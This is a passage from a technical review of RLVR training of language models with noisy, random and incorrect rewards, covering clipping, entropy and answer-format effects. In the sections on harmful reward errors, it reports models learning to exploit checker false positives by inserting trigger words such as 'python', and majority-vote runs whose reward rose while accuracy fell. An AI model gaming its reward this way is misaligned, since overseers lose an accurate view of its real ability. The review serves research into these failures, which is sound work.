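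Each weak or spurious reward therefore failed on at least one model. Models of the same family tended to respond alike, so the team suspected that their pre-training data explained the response. Almost no reward improved models that had already been through reinforcement learning.

The team then ran the same check on two published methods, one-shot RLVR and test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL). TTRL, by Zuo and colleagues, trains a model on the test questions without their answers and rewards agreement with the model's majority answer. Its labels change during training as the majority answers change, whereas Shao and colleagues fixed theirs before training began.

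Both methods worked consistently on Qwen models, where they matched training with ground truth, but they often produced no gain on other models. These runs lasted only 100 steps, so longer training might have helped, though probably not on Llama, because accuracy soon began to fall in Wang and colleagues' own Llama runs.

The division between model families may be less sharp than these results suggest. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of errors in RLVR rewards, that *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports gains from spurious rewards on non-Qwen models too. That study differs from the one behind the results above in prompts, clipping and models, and Gupta and Joshi consider the disagreement unresolved.

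Shao and colleagues' advice to test new RLVR methods on several model families and run a spurious reward as a control doesn't depend on how that disagreement ends. If a new reward raises a Qwen2.5-Math model's MATH-500 score by 20 points, a random reward may do the same.

### How a wrong label can still carry information

Shao and colleagues offer two hypotheses for why training on incorrect labels can still help. One is that many of the labels are close to the truth, so the reward reinforces mostly correct reasoning. The other is that matching any label requires a finished response with an answer the checker can extract, so the reward partly works as a format reward.

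The second effect can outweigh the wrong label, as a hypothetical group of eight rollouts shows. Suppose four rollouts end in the wrong majority answer, one ends in the correct answer, and three run to the length limit without finishing. The four with the majority answer get a reward of 1 and an advantage of +1, while the other four get a reward of 0 and an advantage of −1. Training therefore discourages the correct rollout. But the advantages sum to +3 for the five finished rollouts and −3 for the three unfinished ones, so training also makes the model more likely to finish.

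The scores after 150 steps fit this account. By then the format reward had brought the model to 71.4% and the incorrect labels to 73.6%, so nearly all of the early gain from incorrect labels could come from finishing and boxing an answer. Later the format run's score fell, while the incorrect-label run held steady. The incorrect-label run may have held steady because the model still has to work through the problem in roughly the usual way to match a particular answer, even a wrong one.

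Some of the "incorrect" labels may be right. The wind-pressure problem also comes from DeepScaleR, and its listed answer, 12.8, is less accurate than the 12.7 that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B usually gives. If the larger model also usually gives 12.7 and the checker is strict, this procedure would classify 12.7 as an incorrect label.

Such cases need not be rare. Zhu and Kang, whose work Gupta and Joshi summarise, built a set of supposedly wrong labels from a model's mistakes and found that 16.4% of them were correct, because the reference answers were incomplete or the equivalence check had failed. That was a different dataset, so the rate may not carry over.

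### One problem with a changed label

Wang and colleagues isolated the effect of the label by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the wind-pressure problem alone and changing only its listed answer. The last row of the table shows a run without the part of the loss that uses the reward. Each score is the highest percentage any checkpoint reached on that benchmark.

| Label | Did the model learn to match it? | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
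|---|---|---|---|
| 12.8 (as listed) | Yes | 74.8 | 17.5 |
| 12.7 (correct to one decimal) | Yes | 73.4 | 17.9 |
| 4 (wrong, but the model sometimes gives it) | Yes | 57.0 | 9.2 |
| A large number the model never gives | No | 64.4 | 9.6 |
| No reward | – | 65.4 | 7.1 |

A small error in the label made no clear difference. Whether the label is 12.7 or 12.8 affects only the last step of an otherwise correct derivation.

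Training with the unguessable number worked like training with no reward. No rollout ever matched the number, so only the other terms of the loss, mainly the entropy term, changed the model. Random rewards carry no information either, but with them most groups still produce an update.

Training with the label 4 left the model about 8 points below the run with no reward and almost 18 below the run with the listed label. The untrained model occasionally answered 4, so some rollouts earned a reward, and training made that answer more common until the model gave it reliably. No correct derivation leads to 4, so the reward favoured faulty reasoning. Even so, the model scored much higher than before training, presumably because the entropy term and the need to finish an answer still helped.

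Two differences may explain why Shao and colleagues' study found a 24.1-point gain from incorrect labels rather than this harm. They used the model's most common wrong answers, which often come from reasoning that is nearly right, while 4 was a rare answer and far from the truth. They also trained on many problems. A flawed step that is rewarded on one problem may not be rewarded on the next, but in a one-problem run it is rewarded every time.

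Random wrong labels can also cancel the advantage of a larger training set. When Wang and colleagues gave enough of the 1,209 problems random wrong answers, training on all of them worked less well than training on one correctly labelled problem.

### A scale from correct to inverted rewards

Between a perfect reward and a random one lie the rewards that most RLVR actually uses, from checkers that are usually right. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, describe such a checker by two error rates. The false-positive rate $\rho_0$ is the probability that a wrong answer earns 1, and the false-negative rate $\rho_1$ is the probability that a correct answer earns 0. If $r^*$ is the reward a perfect checker would give and $\tilde r$ the reward the model receives, then

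$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho_0 + J\,r^*, \qquad J = 1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1.$$

$J$ is the probability that a correct answer earns a reward minus the probability that a wrong one does. The constant $\rho_0$ has no effect on the expected update, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. The expected update is therefore the one that correct rewards would give, multiplied by $J$ and by a factor from dividing by the rewards' standard deviation.

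This quantity puts the rewards in this section on one scale. Here $p$ is the share of wrong responses that match the wrong label.

| Reward | Chance of reward if correct | Chance of reward if wrong | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Random | $\gamma$ | $\gamma$ | 0 |
| Incorrect label | 0 | $p$ | $-p$ |
| Inverted | 0 | 1 | −1 |

With majority vote, $J = 1$ on the problems where the label is right and $J = -p$ on the others. With the format reward, $J$ depends on the model. If a checker counts only boxed answers as correct, every correct response has a box, and $J$ equals the share of wrong responses that lack one. The format reward is then weakly informative at first and uninformative once the model boxes every answer.

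Real checkers vary widely on this scale. Gupta and Joshi quote error rates on MATH-500 for two kinds of checker. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its $J$ was about 0.90. A language model used as a checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so its $J$ was about 0.50.

If the error rates are known, inverting the formula gives a corrected reward, $(\tilde r - \rho_0)/J$. This estimate equals the true reward on average, but it becomes very noisy when $J$ is small. At $J = 0$ the reward is random and contains no information about correctness, so the estimate is undefined.

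In GRPO, the correction also has to come after the step that turns rewards into advantages. That step removes any shift or rescaling of the rewards within a group, so it would cancel a correction made earlier.

### When errors in the reward do harm

Rad and colleagues, whose analysis Gupta and Joshi report, predict that a model learns at a speed proportional to $J$ when $J$ is positive, drifts when $J$ is zero, and collapses when $J$ is negative. Their experiments on writing code agreed with this, except that false positives did more damage than false negatives at the same $J$.

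Random errors can do little harm as long as $J$ stays positive. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Lv and colleagues, who flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, which leaves $J$ at 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors. When they flipped half of the rewards, the model learned nothing, as the theory predicts. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% of the rewards flipped, even though $J$ was still 0.4.

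The harm from random errors also depends on the training setup. El Mansouri and colleagues, in another study from the survey, trained for a fixed number of passes, with a KL penalty and without clipping. Random flips lowered their scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points. Restoring clipping in a short test recovered about 6 points, so part of the drop may come from the setup.

Shao and colleagues' results on Qwen2.5-Math don't fit this theory. The random reward has $J = 0$ and the incorrect-label reward has a negative $J$, yet both raised the score by more than 20 points. This may be partly because $J$ measures only how a reward relates to correctness. In the invented group of eight rollouts above, $J$ is about −0.57, but the reward still favours finished responses over unfinished ones. A preference of this kind can't explain the gain from the random reward, which is unrelated to every property of a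 response.

Wrong labels that match a model's typical mistakes do more consistent harm than randomly flipped labels. Gupta and Joshi report that Zhu and Kang varied the share of such labels and tested the model on five mathematics benchmarks. The model lost an average of 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels and 9.8 points with 100%. On MATH-500, it lost 9.0 points with 100% wrong labels, while Shao and colleagues found a gap of 5.0 points between ground-truth and incorrect labels.

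In both studies, training entirely on wrong labels produced a smaller gain than training on correct ones. The results are therefore closer than the titles suggest, since Zhu and Kang called their paper *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. But Zhu and Kang also measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct. When $k$ was greater than 1, the models they trained on wrong labels did worse than the base model, so a model can improve on single attempts and still get worse when allowed several.

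The most damaging reward errors are false positives that the model can learn to produce. In controlled arithmetic tasks, Egashira and colleagues rewarded any response that contained a certain word, even if the answer was wrong. With the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct reward. With "Certainly" as the opening word, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When the trigger word earned the false reward only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

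They found that the damage depended on how often the model used the trigger before training, multiplied by how much extra reward the trigger brought. Wang and colleagues' two wrong labels show why the model's initial behavior matters. One label was 4, which the model sometimes answered and could learn to answer every time. The other was an unguessable number that the model never produced, so that label did no harm beyond withholding the reward.

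Majority-vote training carries a related risk, because a model can earn the full reward by always giving the same answer, whatever the question. At first, though, the rewards are more accurate than the labels. Gupta and Joshi report that at the start of TTRL training, 37% of the majority labels were correct, compared with 92% of the rewards. The wrong answers were scattered, so few matched a wrong label and most correctly earned 0. Even on the problems with wrong labels, about 87% of the rewards must have been correct. Majority-vote training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, though the model trained on the AIME questions themselves.

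Longer training on larger sets usually collapses. He et al., also in the survey, studied several rewards that a model computes from its own outputs. Training with every one of them eventually collapsed, by about step 1,000 even in the most stable settings. In one majority-vote run, the accuracy of the reward fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within 260 steps while the reward kept rising. The majority-vote run in Shao et al. lasted 300 steps and used labels fixed in advance, so it provides little evidence about longer training.

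In one study in the survey, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented the collapse when the researchers chose those problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

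## How can a reward that carries no information improve a model?

Qwen2.5-Math-7B already solves many of its training problems, but Shao and colleagues argue that this does not explain its gains from random rewards. If most of the rewarded responses are correct, training does reinforce correct responses. However, GRPO scores each response against the others in its group, so most of the penalised responses are then correct too.

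Suppose 12 of 16 rollouts are correct, and fair coin flips give a reward of 1 to six of those and two of the four wrong ones. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each rewarded rollout gets an advantage of +1 and each unrewarded one gets −1. The advantages sum to zero for both the correct rollouts and the wrong ones. In another group, the correct rollouts may have a positive total and the wrong ones a negative total, but the reverse is equally likely.

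The expected advantage is therefore zero for every response. If random rewards push a model in a consistent direction, that direction has to come from another part of the algorithm. Shao and colleagues proposed clipping as the source.

### The expected gradient with clipping

In the GRPO objective, the gradient of a token's term is $A\,\nabla_\theta \rho$, where $\rho$ is again the ratio of the token's current probability to its old one. Clipping makes this gradient zero in two cases:

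- the advantage is positive and the ratio is already above $1+\varepsilon$;
- the advantage is negative and the ratio is already below $1-\varepsilon$.

With a random reward, the advantage is independent of the token and averages zero. Its positive and negative parts therefore have the same average size,

$$\mu = \mathbb{E}[\max(A, 0)] = \mathbb{E}[\max(-A, 0)],$$

which is about 0.48 for fair coin flips in groups of 16. Averaging the gradient over the advantage gives a different result in each range of the ratio.

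| Ratio $\rho$ | Gradient if $A > 0$ | Gradient if $A < 0$ | Expected gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $1-\varepsilon$ | $A\,\nabla_\theta\rho$ | 0 | $+\mu\,\nabla_\theta\rho$ |
| Between the limits | $A\,\nabla_\theta\rho$ | $A\,\nabla_\theta\rho$ | 0 |
| Above $1+\varepsilon$ | 0 | $A\,\nabla_\theta\rho$ | $-\mu\,\nabla_\theta\rho$ |

Upward and downward pushes on a token's probability cancel between the limits. Above the ceiling, clipping removes only the upward pushes, so on average the probability falls. Below the floor, it removes only the downward pushes, so the probability rises.

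This calculation assumes that a token's advantage is also independent of its current ratio. That is reasonable for Shao and colleagues' runs, which sampled 1,024 rollouts per step and made eight updates, each on a different batch of 128. By the last batch, the policy has moved because of the other seven, whose coin flips are unrelated. If an algorithm reused the same rollouts for several updates, most tokens above their ceilings would have positive advantages, and the downward push would be weaker.

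Averaging over the tokens that the old policy might produce at one position simplifies the result further. Each token counts in proportion to its old probability, which cancels the denominator of $\rho$. The expected gradient is then

$$\mu\,\nabla_\theta\big(P_{\text{low}} - P_{\text{high}}\big),$$

where $P_{\text{low}}$ is the total current probability of the tokens below their floors and $P_{\text{high}}$ that of the tokens above their ceilings. Clipping thus pulls the policy back towards where it stood at the start of the step. To change the model's habits over hundreds of steps, this pull has to affect some tokens more than others.

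### Common and rare tokens

The limits are proportional to a token's old probability. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with an old probability of 0.9 has a ceiling of $1.2 \times 0.9 = 1.08$. No probability can exceed 1, so the downward push never applies to this token, or to any other whose old probability is above $1/1.2 \approx 0.83$. A token with an old probability of 0.02 has a ceiling of 0.024, so the downward push applies once its probability has risen by more than 0.4 percentage points.

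Shao and colleagues infer that clipping favours what the model already tends to write. Random updates raise and lower the probabilities of both rare and common tokens, but clipping soon limits further increases for rare tokens, while common ones can keep rising. Over many steps, the model becomes more likely to use its usual wording and methods. If these methods tend to work, accuracy improves even though the reward contained no information about it.

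Clipping also sets a floor on each token's probability. For the token at 0.02, the floor is 0.016, and clipping pushes the probability back up when it falls below that, which preserves variety. For the token at 0.9, the floor is 0.72, but its odds would have to fall from 9 to 1 to about 2.6 to 1 to reach it. The rare token reaches one of its limits as soon as its odds change by about a fifth. Most clipping therefore affects uncommon tokens, and the overall effect depends on whether the ceiling or the floor matters more for them.

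Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed the two limits separately. They measured the effect on entropy, which is low when a policy concentrates on a few tokens. If the surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, entropy $H$ is the average surprise of the tokens the policy produces. In a simplified version of the algorithm with random rewards, one update changes entropy approximately in proportion to

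$$p_{\text{low}}\,(S_{\text{low}} - H) \;-\; p_{\text{high}}\,(S_{\text{high}} - H).$$

Here $p_{\text{low}}$ is the chance that a token drawn from the current policy is below its floor, and $S_{\text{low}}$ is the average surprise of such tokens. The other pair is defined the same way for tokens above their ceilings. If the tokens outside the limits are more surprising than average, both brackets are positive, so the floor raises entropy and the ceiling lowers it.

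The condition usually holds for pretrained language models, which put most of their probability on a few tokens in a given context, but it may not hold for other distributions. When Park and colleagues trained with random rewards and both limits at 0.2, the ceiling had the larger effect, and entropy fell in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models. This may be partly because a token has more probability above its ceiling than below its floor, so the push on it is stronger.

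Park and colleagues describe gains from random rewards as a predictable consequence of this fall in entropy. But the fall alone seems insufficient, because they also found it in Llama and OLMo models, and those families gained little or nothing from random rewards in Shao and colleagues' runs. Relying more on its usual methods can help a model only if those methods are good.

### Testing the explanation

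Shao and colleagues first varied $\gamma$, the probability that a response earns a reward. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15 to 20 points on MATH-500 when $\gamma$ was 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 or 0.001. At $\gamma = 0$, every reward is the same, so no group produces a gradient, and the model didn't change. In the other runs, accuracy fluctuated at first, then climbed at a speed that varied with $\gamma$ and stayed high.

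The gain at $\gamma = 0.001$ is surprising because rewards were rare. A group of 16 contains at least one reward with probability $1 - 0.999^{16} \approx 1.6\%$, so only about one of the 64 groups in each step produced any reward gradient. Typically, one response in that group, chosen by chance, got an advantage of +3.87 and the other 15 got −0.26.

Clipping could have acted only on the tokens of that group, since all other tokens had an advantage of zero. It is not obvious that so little clipping would produce almost the same gain as at $\gamma = 0.5$. Common optimisers divide each update by the recent size of the gradient, so rare gradients can still move a model a long way, but this scaling would enlarge both the random part of the movement and the part due to clipping.

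A more direct test is to train without clipping. Shao and colleagues did this in three ways:

1. They deleted the clipping rule from the code and kept the eight updates per step.
2. They enlarged the batch for each update to all 1,024 rollouts, so that each step had a single update.
3. They sampled only 128 rollouts per step, again with a single update.

Clipping has no effect in a step with only one update. With normal clipping, the score rose by about 21 points, and the average probability of the sampled tokens also rose. Without clipping, that probability stayed about the same, and none of the three ways of removing clipping gave a robust improvement within 650 steps.

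The runs with one update per step are a weak test because they made only an eighth as many updates per step as the normal run. Their 650 updates correspond to about 81 steps of the normal run. Random rewards work slowly, and the normal run was still improving after 150 steps, so a similar gain might have appeared with more training.

Deleting the clipping rule is the better comparison because it keeps the number of updates the same. It also gave the most erratic results, as some random seeds led to high accuracy and others made the model worse. On average, these runs did not improve meaningfully, whereas the runs with clipping improved consistently.

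Shao and colleagues suggest that noise in the updates sometimes reinforces a useful way of reasoning by chance. This could happen even when the expected gradient is zero, because individual updates still change the model, and without clipping nothing limits how far they can move each token's probability. Their tests therefore suggest that clipping made the gain more reliable, but not that a gain requires clipping.

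### A second study with the opposite result

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (December 2025) is the most detailed challenge to this explanation. The team trained the same model on the same DeepScaleR data with fair coin flips as rewards, groups of 16, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and the same learning rate, and ran several seeds with and without clipping. Turning clipping off often improved the MATH-500 score, and leaving clipping on could lower the score.

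They also tried stricter clipping limits of 0.15 and 0.1, with six runs each. At every setting, some runs failed to improve, while the successful ones ended at about 70%. Among the runs that improved, stricter clipping mainly reduced the spread between seeds. If clipping supplied the useful signal, its strength should probably have made more difference.

The team support these results by calculating how much clipping can change the objective. They split the objective into its value without clipping and the correction made by the upper limit. For their training settings, they derive that the unclipped part is on average at least 17 times as large as the correction. The correction is small because clipping was rare, affecting about 0.1% of tokens on average and never more than 0.2%. The team consider rates of up to about 1% usual for GRPO.

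The factor of 17 is weaker evidence than it looks because it depends heavily on the probability assumed for the least likely token. The team assume one in a million. If the probability were one in ten million, the same formula would guarantee a ratio of only about 0.002, which is too low to rule anything out.

The other reason is that the calculation compares sizes and ignores direction. Under random rewards the unclipped part is noise, so its total effect grows with the square root of the number of updates, while an effect that always points the same way grows in proportion to that number. If the consistent effect were a seventeenth of the size of the noise at each update, the two totals would be equal after about $17^2 \approx 290$ updates, or 36 steps of eight updates. The effect of clipping is unlikely to be that consistent, so it could need far longer. Still, a small correction can matter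 over a long run, and the training curves are better evidence against Shao and colleagues' explanation than the bound is.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* accepts that clipping changes the policy. Entropy fell steadily during training with clipping and rose without it. The paper concludes that clipping regulates entropy and keeps training stable but supplies no learning signal.

The rise in entropy has a separate explanation, because to a first approximation random rewards without clipping leave entropy unchanged. The team calculated the next term, which is proportional to the square of the step size. For a policy that chooses between two options, one with probability $\beta$, the expected change has the opposite sign to

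$$\Phi = 1 + (1 - 2\beta)\,\ln\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}.$$

$\Phi$ is about 0.92 at $\beta = 0.6$, where entropy falls, and about −0.76 at $\beta = 0.9$, where entropy rises. Its sign changes where the likelier option has a probability of about 0.82, so random updates tend to spread out a policy that is already very lopsided. The team estimated the corresponding quantity for Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64 responses to each of 500 training questions. It was negative for 358 of the questions, which fits the rise in entropy they observed.

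Clipping can also be necessary to keep a run from failing. When R1-Distill-Llama-8B was trained without it, the model's MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but around step 150 the gradients became extremely large and accuracy dropped sharply.

### Do stronger models lose less to chance?

If clipping does not produce the gain, something else must explain why some models improve and others do not. *Exploration vs Exploitation* proposes that the difference depends on how many of a model's responses are correct. Random rewards produce both false positives and false negatives, and the paper calculates how much these errors harm training.

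Suppose $n$ of $G$ rollouts are correct. Under a perfect reward, the correct rollouts' rewards exceed the group mean by a total of $n(1 - n/G)$. Under a coin flip, the expected total is zero. The expected loss and its variance are therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta] = \frac{n(G-n)}{G}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\Delta) = \frac{n(G-n)}{4G}.$$

In a group of 16, the expected loss is 4 with 8 correct rollouts, 3 with 12, and 0.94 with 15. The standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.87 and then 0.48. The team use these decreases to explain why training curves were smoother for models that started near 70% accuracy than for those near 50%. They also prove that once most rollouts are correct, groups in which rewarded wrong answers outnumber unrewarded correct ones account for a smaller share of the loss. They infer that stronger models are more likely to gain from random rewards.

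The formulas explain the smoother curves better than they explain the gains. They are symmetrical, so a model with 4 correct rollouts out of 16 has the same expected loss as one with 12. More importantly, the expected loss equals everything a perfect reward would have contributed. Stronger models lose less only because a perfect reward would have contributed less, and the average contribution that remains is zero for every model. Something other than this average must therefore produce the improvement.

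The experiments partly support the link between a model's strength and its gains. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not match the gains of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, did match them with clipping, and also without clipping until it collapsed. The team then replaced the DeepScaleR problems with harder ones from past AIME contests. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy fluctuated without much improvement over 20 passes through the data, while R1-Distill-Llama-8B and the larger QwQ-32B improved steadily in the early passes.

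These models differ in more than their strength on the training problems. R1-Distill-Llama-8B and QwQ-32B write long chains of reasoning, and the team allowed them 8,192 tokens per response. A model that often reaches that limit can score higher by learning to finish sooner, without reasoning any better. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two checkpoints of one model on identical responses with identical random rewards and got different gains, so the accuracy of the responses cannot be the whole explanation.

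The results show that gains from random rewards are not unique to Qwen2.5-Math. However, the distilled Llama model provides the only evidence from outside the Qwen family, because QwQ-32B is also from Alibaba's Qwen team.

The team's argument that contamination cannot explain the gains is less convincing. They point out that none of DeepScaleR's sources appear in the listed training data of Qwen2.5-Math. This makes the training problems unlikely to be familiar to the model, but the team tested mainly on MATH-500, and other researchers have found that this model is contaminated on that benchmark. The paper is also inconsistent about the distilled Llama model. In the main text, the team write that both its base model and its teacher show contamination on MATH-500, but in an appendix they describe Llama as a family with no reported contamination.

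### Raising and lowering entropy without a reward

Clipping clearly lowers entropy, whatever its link with the score. If lower entropy caused the gains, training a model directly to lower its entropy should help, and training it to raise its entropy should not.

The first prediction has support. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained models to minimise the entropy of their token distributions, without checking the answers, and reported substantial gains in reasoning. They argue that greater confidence brings out ability the model already has. Gao and colleagues improved a model with the same approach, using a single problem without its answer.

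A third group, Cui and colleagues, found a similar pattern in ordinary RLVR. They fitted $R = -a\,e^{H} + b$ to performance $R$ and entropy $H$, where $a$ is positive. Performance rises as entropy falls, up to a maximum of $b - a$ when entropy reaches zero. On this account, a model that loses its entropy early stops improving early.

The second prediction fails. The entropy term in Wang and colleagues' one-shot experiments increases entropy, yet training with that term alone, without any reward, brought Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to 63.4% on MATH-500. The runs with random rewards also include every combination of entropy and performance.

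| Effect on entropy | Score rose | Score did not rise |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | Agarwal and colleagues; some clipped runs on DeepScaleR | Clipped runs of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on past AIME problems |
| Higher | Wang and colleagues' entropy-only run; many unclipped runs on DeepScaleR | Some unclipped runs on past AIME problems |

Entropy therefore cannot be the direct cause in all of these cases. However, the two kinds of entropy-only training are not exact opposites. They used different objectives, and Wang and colleagues' score comes from the best checkpoint.

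Entropy is also an average over all tokens, so it does not show which ones changed. Sharpening a distribution helps if the most likely continuation leads to a good solution, and flattening it helps if that continuation is a bad habit. Shao and colleagues found one such habit in Qwen2.5-Math models, which repeat themselves more than Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models do. Making the next token less predictable could help a model leave a loop, while making it more predictable could help it finish a standard derivation. Either change would give the checker more answers to read. Agarwal and colleagues' result and Wang and colleagues' result could both occur without the model learning any mathematics.

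### Which findings conflict?

All three studies of clipping agree that it makes the policy more concentrated under random rewards. Shao and colleagues observed rising token probabilities, while Park and colleagues and *Exploration vs Exploitation* reported falling entropy. The theories are also compatible. Park and colleagues calculated only the first-order change in entropy. Without clipping, that change is zero, and the rise in entropy in *Exploration vs Exploitation* comes from the second-order term.

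The two studies report conflicting effects of clipping on scores, although they used the same model, training data and main settings. Shao and colleagues got consistent gains with clipping and none on average without it, whereas *Exploration vs Exploitation* reports frequent gains without clipping and some declines with it. Successful runs in both studies ended at similar scores, about 70% on MATH-500, so the studies differ mainly in how often a run succeeds. Each condition had only a handful of seeds, and results varied widely between them, so chance may explain part of the difference.

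*Exploration vs Exploitation* reports one difference between its set-up and that of Shao and colleagues, which is that only its own prompt told the model to put the final answer in a box. But Shao and colleagues report using Qwen2.5-Math's standard system prompt, which does ask for a box, so this difference may not exist.

Comparing studies requires knowing both the value of $\varepsilon$ and the share of tokens that clipping affected, because clipping can be switched on and have no effect. In Shao and colleagues' runs with a single update per step, for example, clipping could not affect any token.

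Other results seem to conflict because the experiments differed. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards did not improve ordinary Llama models, while the Llama model that improved in *Exploration vs Exploitation* had learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did improve, but only after more than 100 steps, so the result may depend on the length of training.

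Oertell and colleagues found that random rewards did not reliably improve reasoning and sometimes harmed it. They attribute the reported gains to details of the algorithm and faults in evaluation. However, they used a fifth of Shao and colleagues' learning rate and half their batch size, trained on MATH instead of DeepScaleR, and cut responses off at 1,024 tokens. A lower learning rate changes the policy less between samplings, so fewer tokens fall outside the clipping range. Their result shows that the gain depends on the set-up, but they did not test whether clipping caused the gain in Shao and colleagues' runs. Their concern about evaluation applies more widely, because a score on MATH-500 depends on whether a response finishes within the token limit and in a form the checker can read.

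## How much of the gain is answer format, prompt wording or a low starting score?

A model that often fails to give an answer the grading program can read can gain many points just by finishing its responses. Wang and colleagues found that, before training, only about 60% of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's responses to MATH-500 contained a boxed answer.

### How a capable model can score 36%

The grader searches a response for `\boxed{}`, takes the expression inside and compares it with the reference answer, usually accepting equivalent forms such as 1/2 and 0.5. If it can't extract an answer, it marks the response wrong, however good the reasoning. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025), which trains models with rewards for format and length instead of correctness, treats a correct format as necessary but not sufficient for a correct answer.

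Base models can fail this requirement for reasons that have little to do with mathematics. When Wang and colleagues gave the untrained 1.5B model a cubic equation to solve, it copied the equation, then wrote "Highlight" repeatedly without giving an answer. About 40% of its responses to MATH-500 ended in repetition, compared with about 20% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 2% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. These responses run on to the token limit, which was 3,072 in their tests. The Llama model has far fewer loops to eliminate, which may be one reason its scores rise less.

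When the box is missing, the model could still have reached the right answer and simply left it unboxed. Wang and colleagues checked this by having a second model, QwQ-32B, judge whether each response contained the correct answer anywhere, boxed or not. The table shows how the run on the wind-pressure problem progressed (all figures in %).

| Training step | Responses with a box | Accuracy by the grader | Accuracy by the judge |
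|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.6 | 36.0 | 35.8 |
| 20 | 83.6 | 53.8 | 57.2 |
| 60 | 97.4 | 69.8 | 70.6 |
| 500 | 96.6 | 70.4 | 71.8 |
| 1,860 | 94.2 | 74.0 | 74.6 |

The judge and the grader nearly agree at every step, so the untrained model was not writing correct answers outside the box. "Format repair" here mostly means that the model learns to reach an answer at all.

Almost 34 of the 38 points gained over the run came in the first 60 steps, while the share of boxed responses rose from 60% to 97%. After that, accuracy rose another 4.2 points, or 21 problems, even though the share of boxed responses fell slightly. An increase in boxed responses can't explain this late gain, but the gain is slightly overstated because it is measured at step 1,860, the run's best checkpoint on MATH-500.

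Boxing more answers may not explain all of the early gain either. If all of the untrained model's correct answers were in boxes, about 60% of its boxed answers were right. At that rate, boxing 97.4% of responses would give a score of about 59%, well below the 69.8% the model reached. The problems the model got stuck on were probably harder than average, so the expected score would be even lower. The answers therefore probably became more accurate within the first 60 steps.

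### Rewarding the format alone

Wang and colleagues also trained the model on the wind-pressure problem with a format reward, which was given for any answer the grader could extract. The table compares it with the usual outcome reward, which is given only for the listed answer. The last column is the gain from the format reward divided by the gain from the outcome reward.

| Benchmark | Before | Format reward | Outcome reward | Share of gain |
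|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 36.0 | 65.4 | 72.8 | 80% |
| OlympiadBench | 22.2 | 31.6 | 33.5 | 83% |
| AMC 2023 | 28.1 | 43.8 | 51.6 | 67% |
| Minerva Math | 8.1 | 22.1 | 29.8 | 65% |
| AIME 2024 | 6.7 | 8.8 | 15.4 | 24% |
| AIME 2025 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 7.1 | none |
| Average | 17.6 | 29.2 | 35.0 | 67% |

The format reward accounted for four fifths of the gain on MATH-500 and two thirds of the average gain. It did little on AIME, where finishing more responses doesn't help much if the model can't solve the problems. The extra 6.6 points from the outcome reward on AIME 2024 are two more problems out of 30.

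The remaining 7.4-point gap on MATH-500 is probably not just noise. The random seed could explain a gap of this size between two single runs, but training on the full pool of 1,209 problems gave a similar result, with 65.0% for the format reward and 73.6% for the outcome reward. The outcome reward also led by 5.0 points on the six-benchmark average after training on the single problem without the entropy term. The models boxed their answers about equally often under both rewards, so the difference lies in how often the answers were right.

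An outcome reward doesn't always produce this extra gain. Training on the simplified cube-root problem gave an average of 30.0%, barely above the 28.7% from the format reward on the full pool. Entropy-only training also improved the model about as much as the format reward did, and Wang and colleagues suspect that this gain comes from fixing the answer format.

The 7.4-point gap is not an exact measure of the reasoning that RLVR adds. Longer training with a format reward can lower accuracy, as it did in Shao and colleagues' 7B run. If a similar effect held back the 1.5B model, the gap overstates what rewarding correct answers contributes.

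The format reward can also change more than the format. When Shao and colleagues trained the 7B model with a version that rewarded only boxed responses without Python code, the format reward no longer improved its score. If only boxing mattered, the model could have gained just as much without code, so part of what looks like format repair seems to be a change in how it works through problems.

### Prompting instead of training

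A prompt can fix some of the same faults without changing the model's parameters. Wang and colleagues placed the wind-pressure problem, with a solution the model had generated, before each test question. They compared this prompt with the worked examples in Qwen's official evaluation code.

| Method | 1.5B, MATH-500 | 1.5B, average | 7B, MATH-500 | 7B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No example | 36.0 | 17.6 | 51.0 | 22.4 |
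| First official example | 34.6 | 14.2 | 54.0 | 20.6 |
| Four official examples | 49.8 | 18.0 | 59.2 | 21.7 |
| Wind-pressure example | 59.0 | 25.5 | 75.4 | 37.4 |
| One-shot RLVR on the wind-pressure problem | 72.8 | 35.0 | 79.2 | 40.2 |

Including the solved problem in the 7B model's prompt gives most of the benefit of training on it for hundreds of steps. On MATH-500, one-shot RLVR scores 28.2 points higher than the prompt without the example, but only 3.8 points higher than the prompt with it. On Minerva Math, OlympiadBench and AIME 2025, the prompt with the example scored 2 to 3 points higher than one-shot RLVR, though gaps this small could be due to chance.

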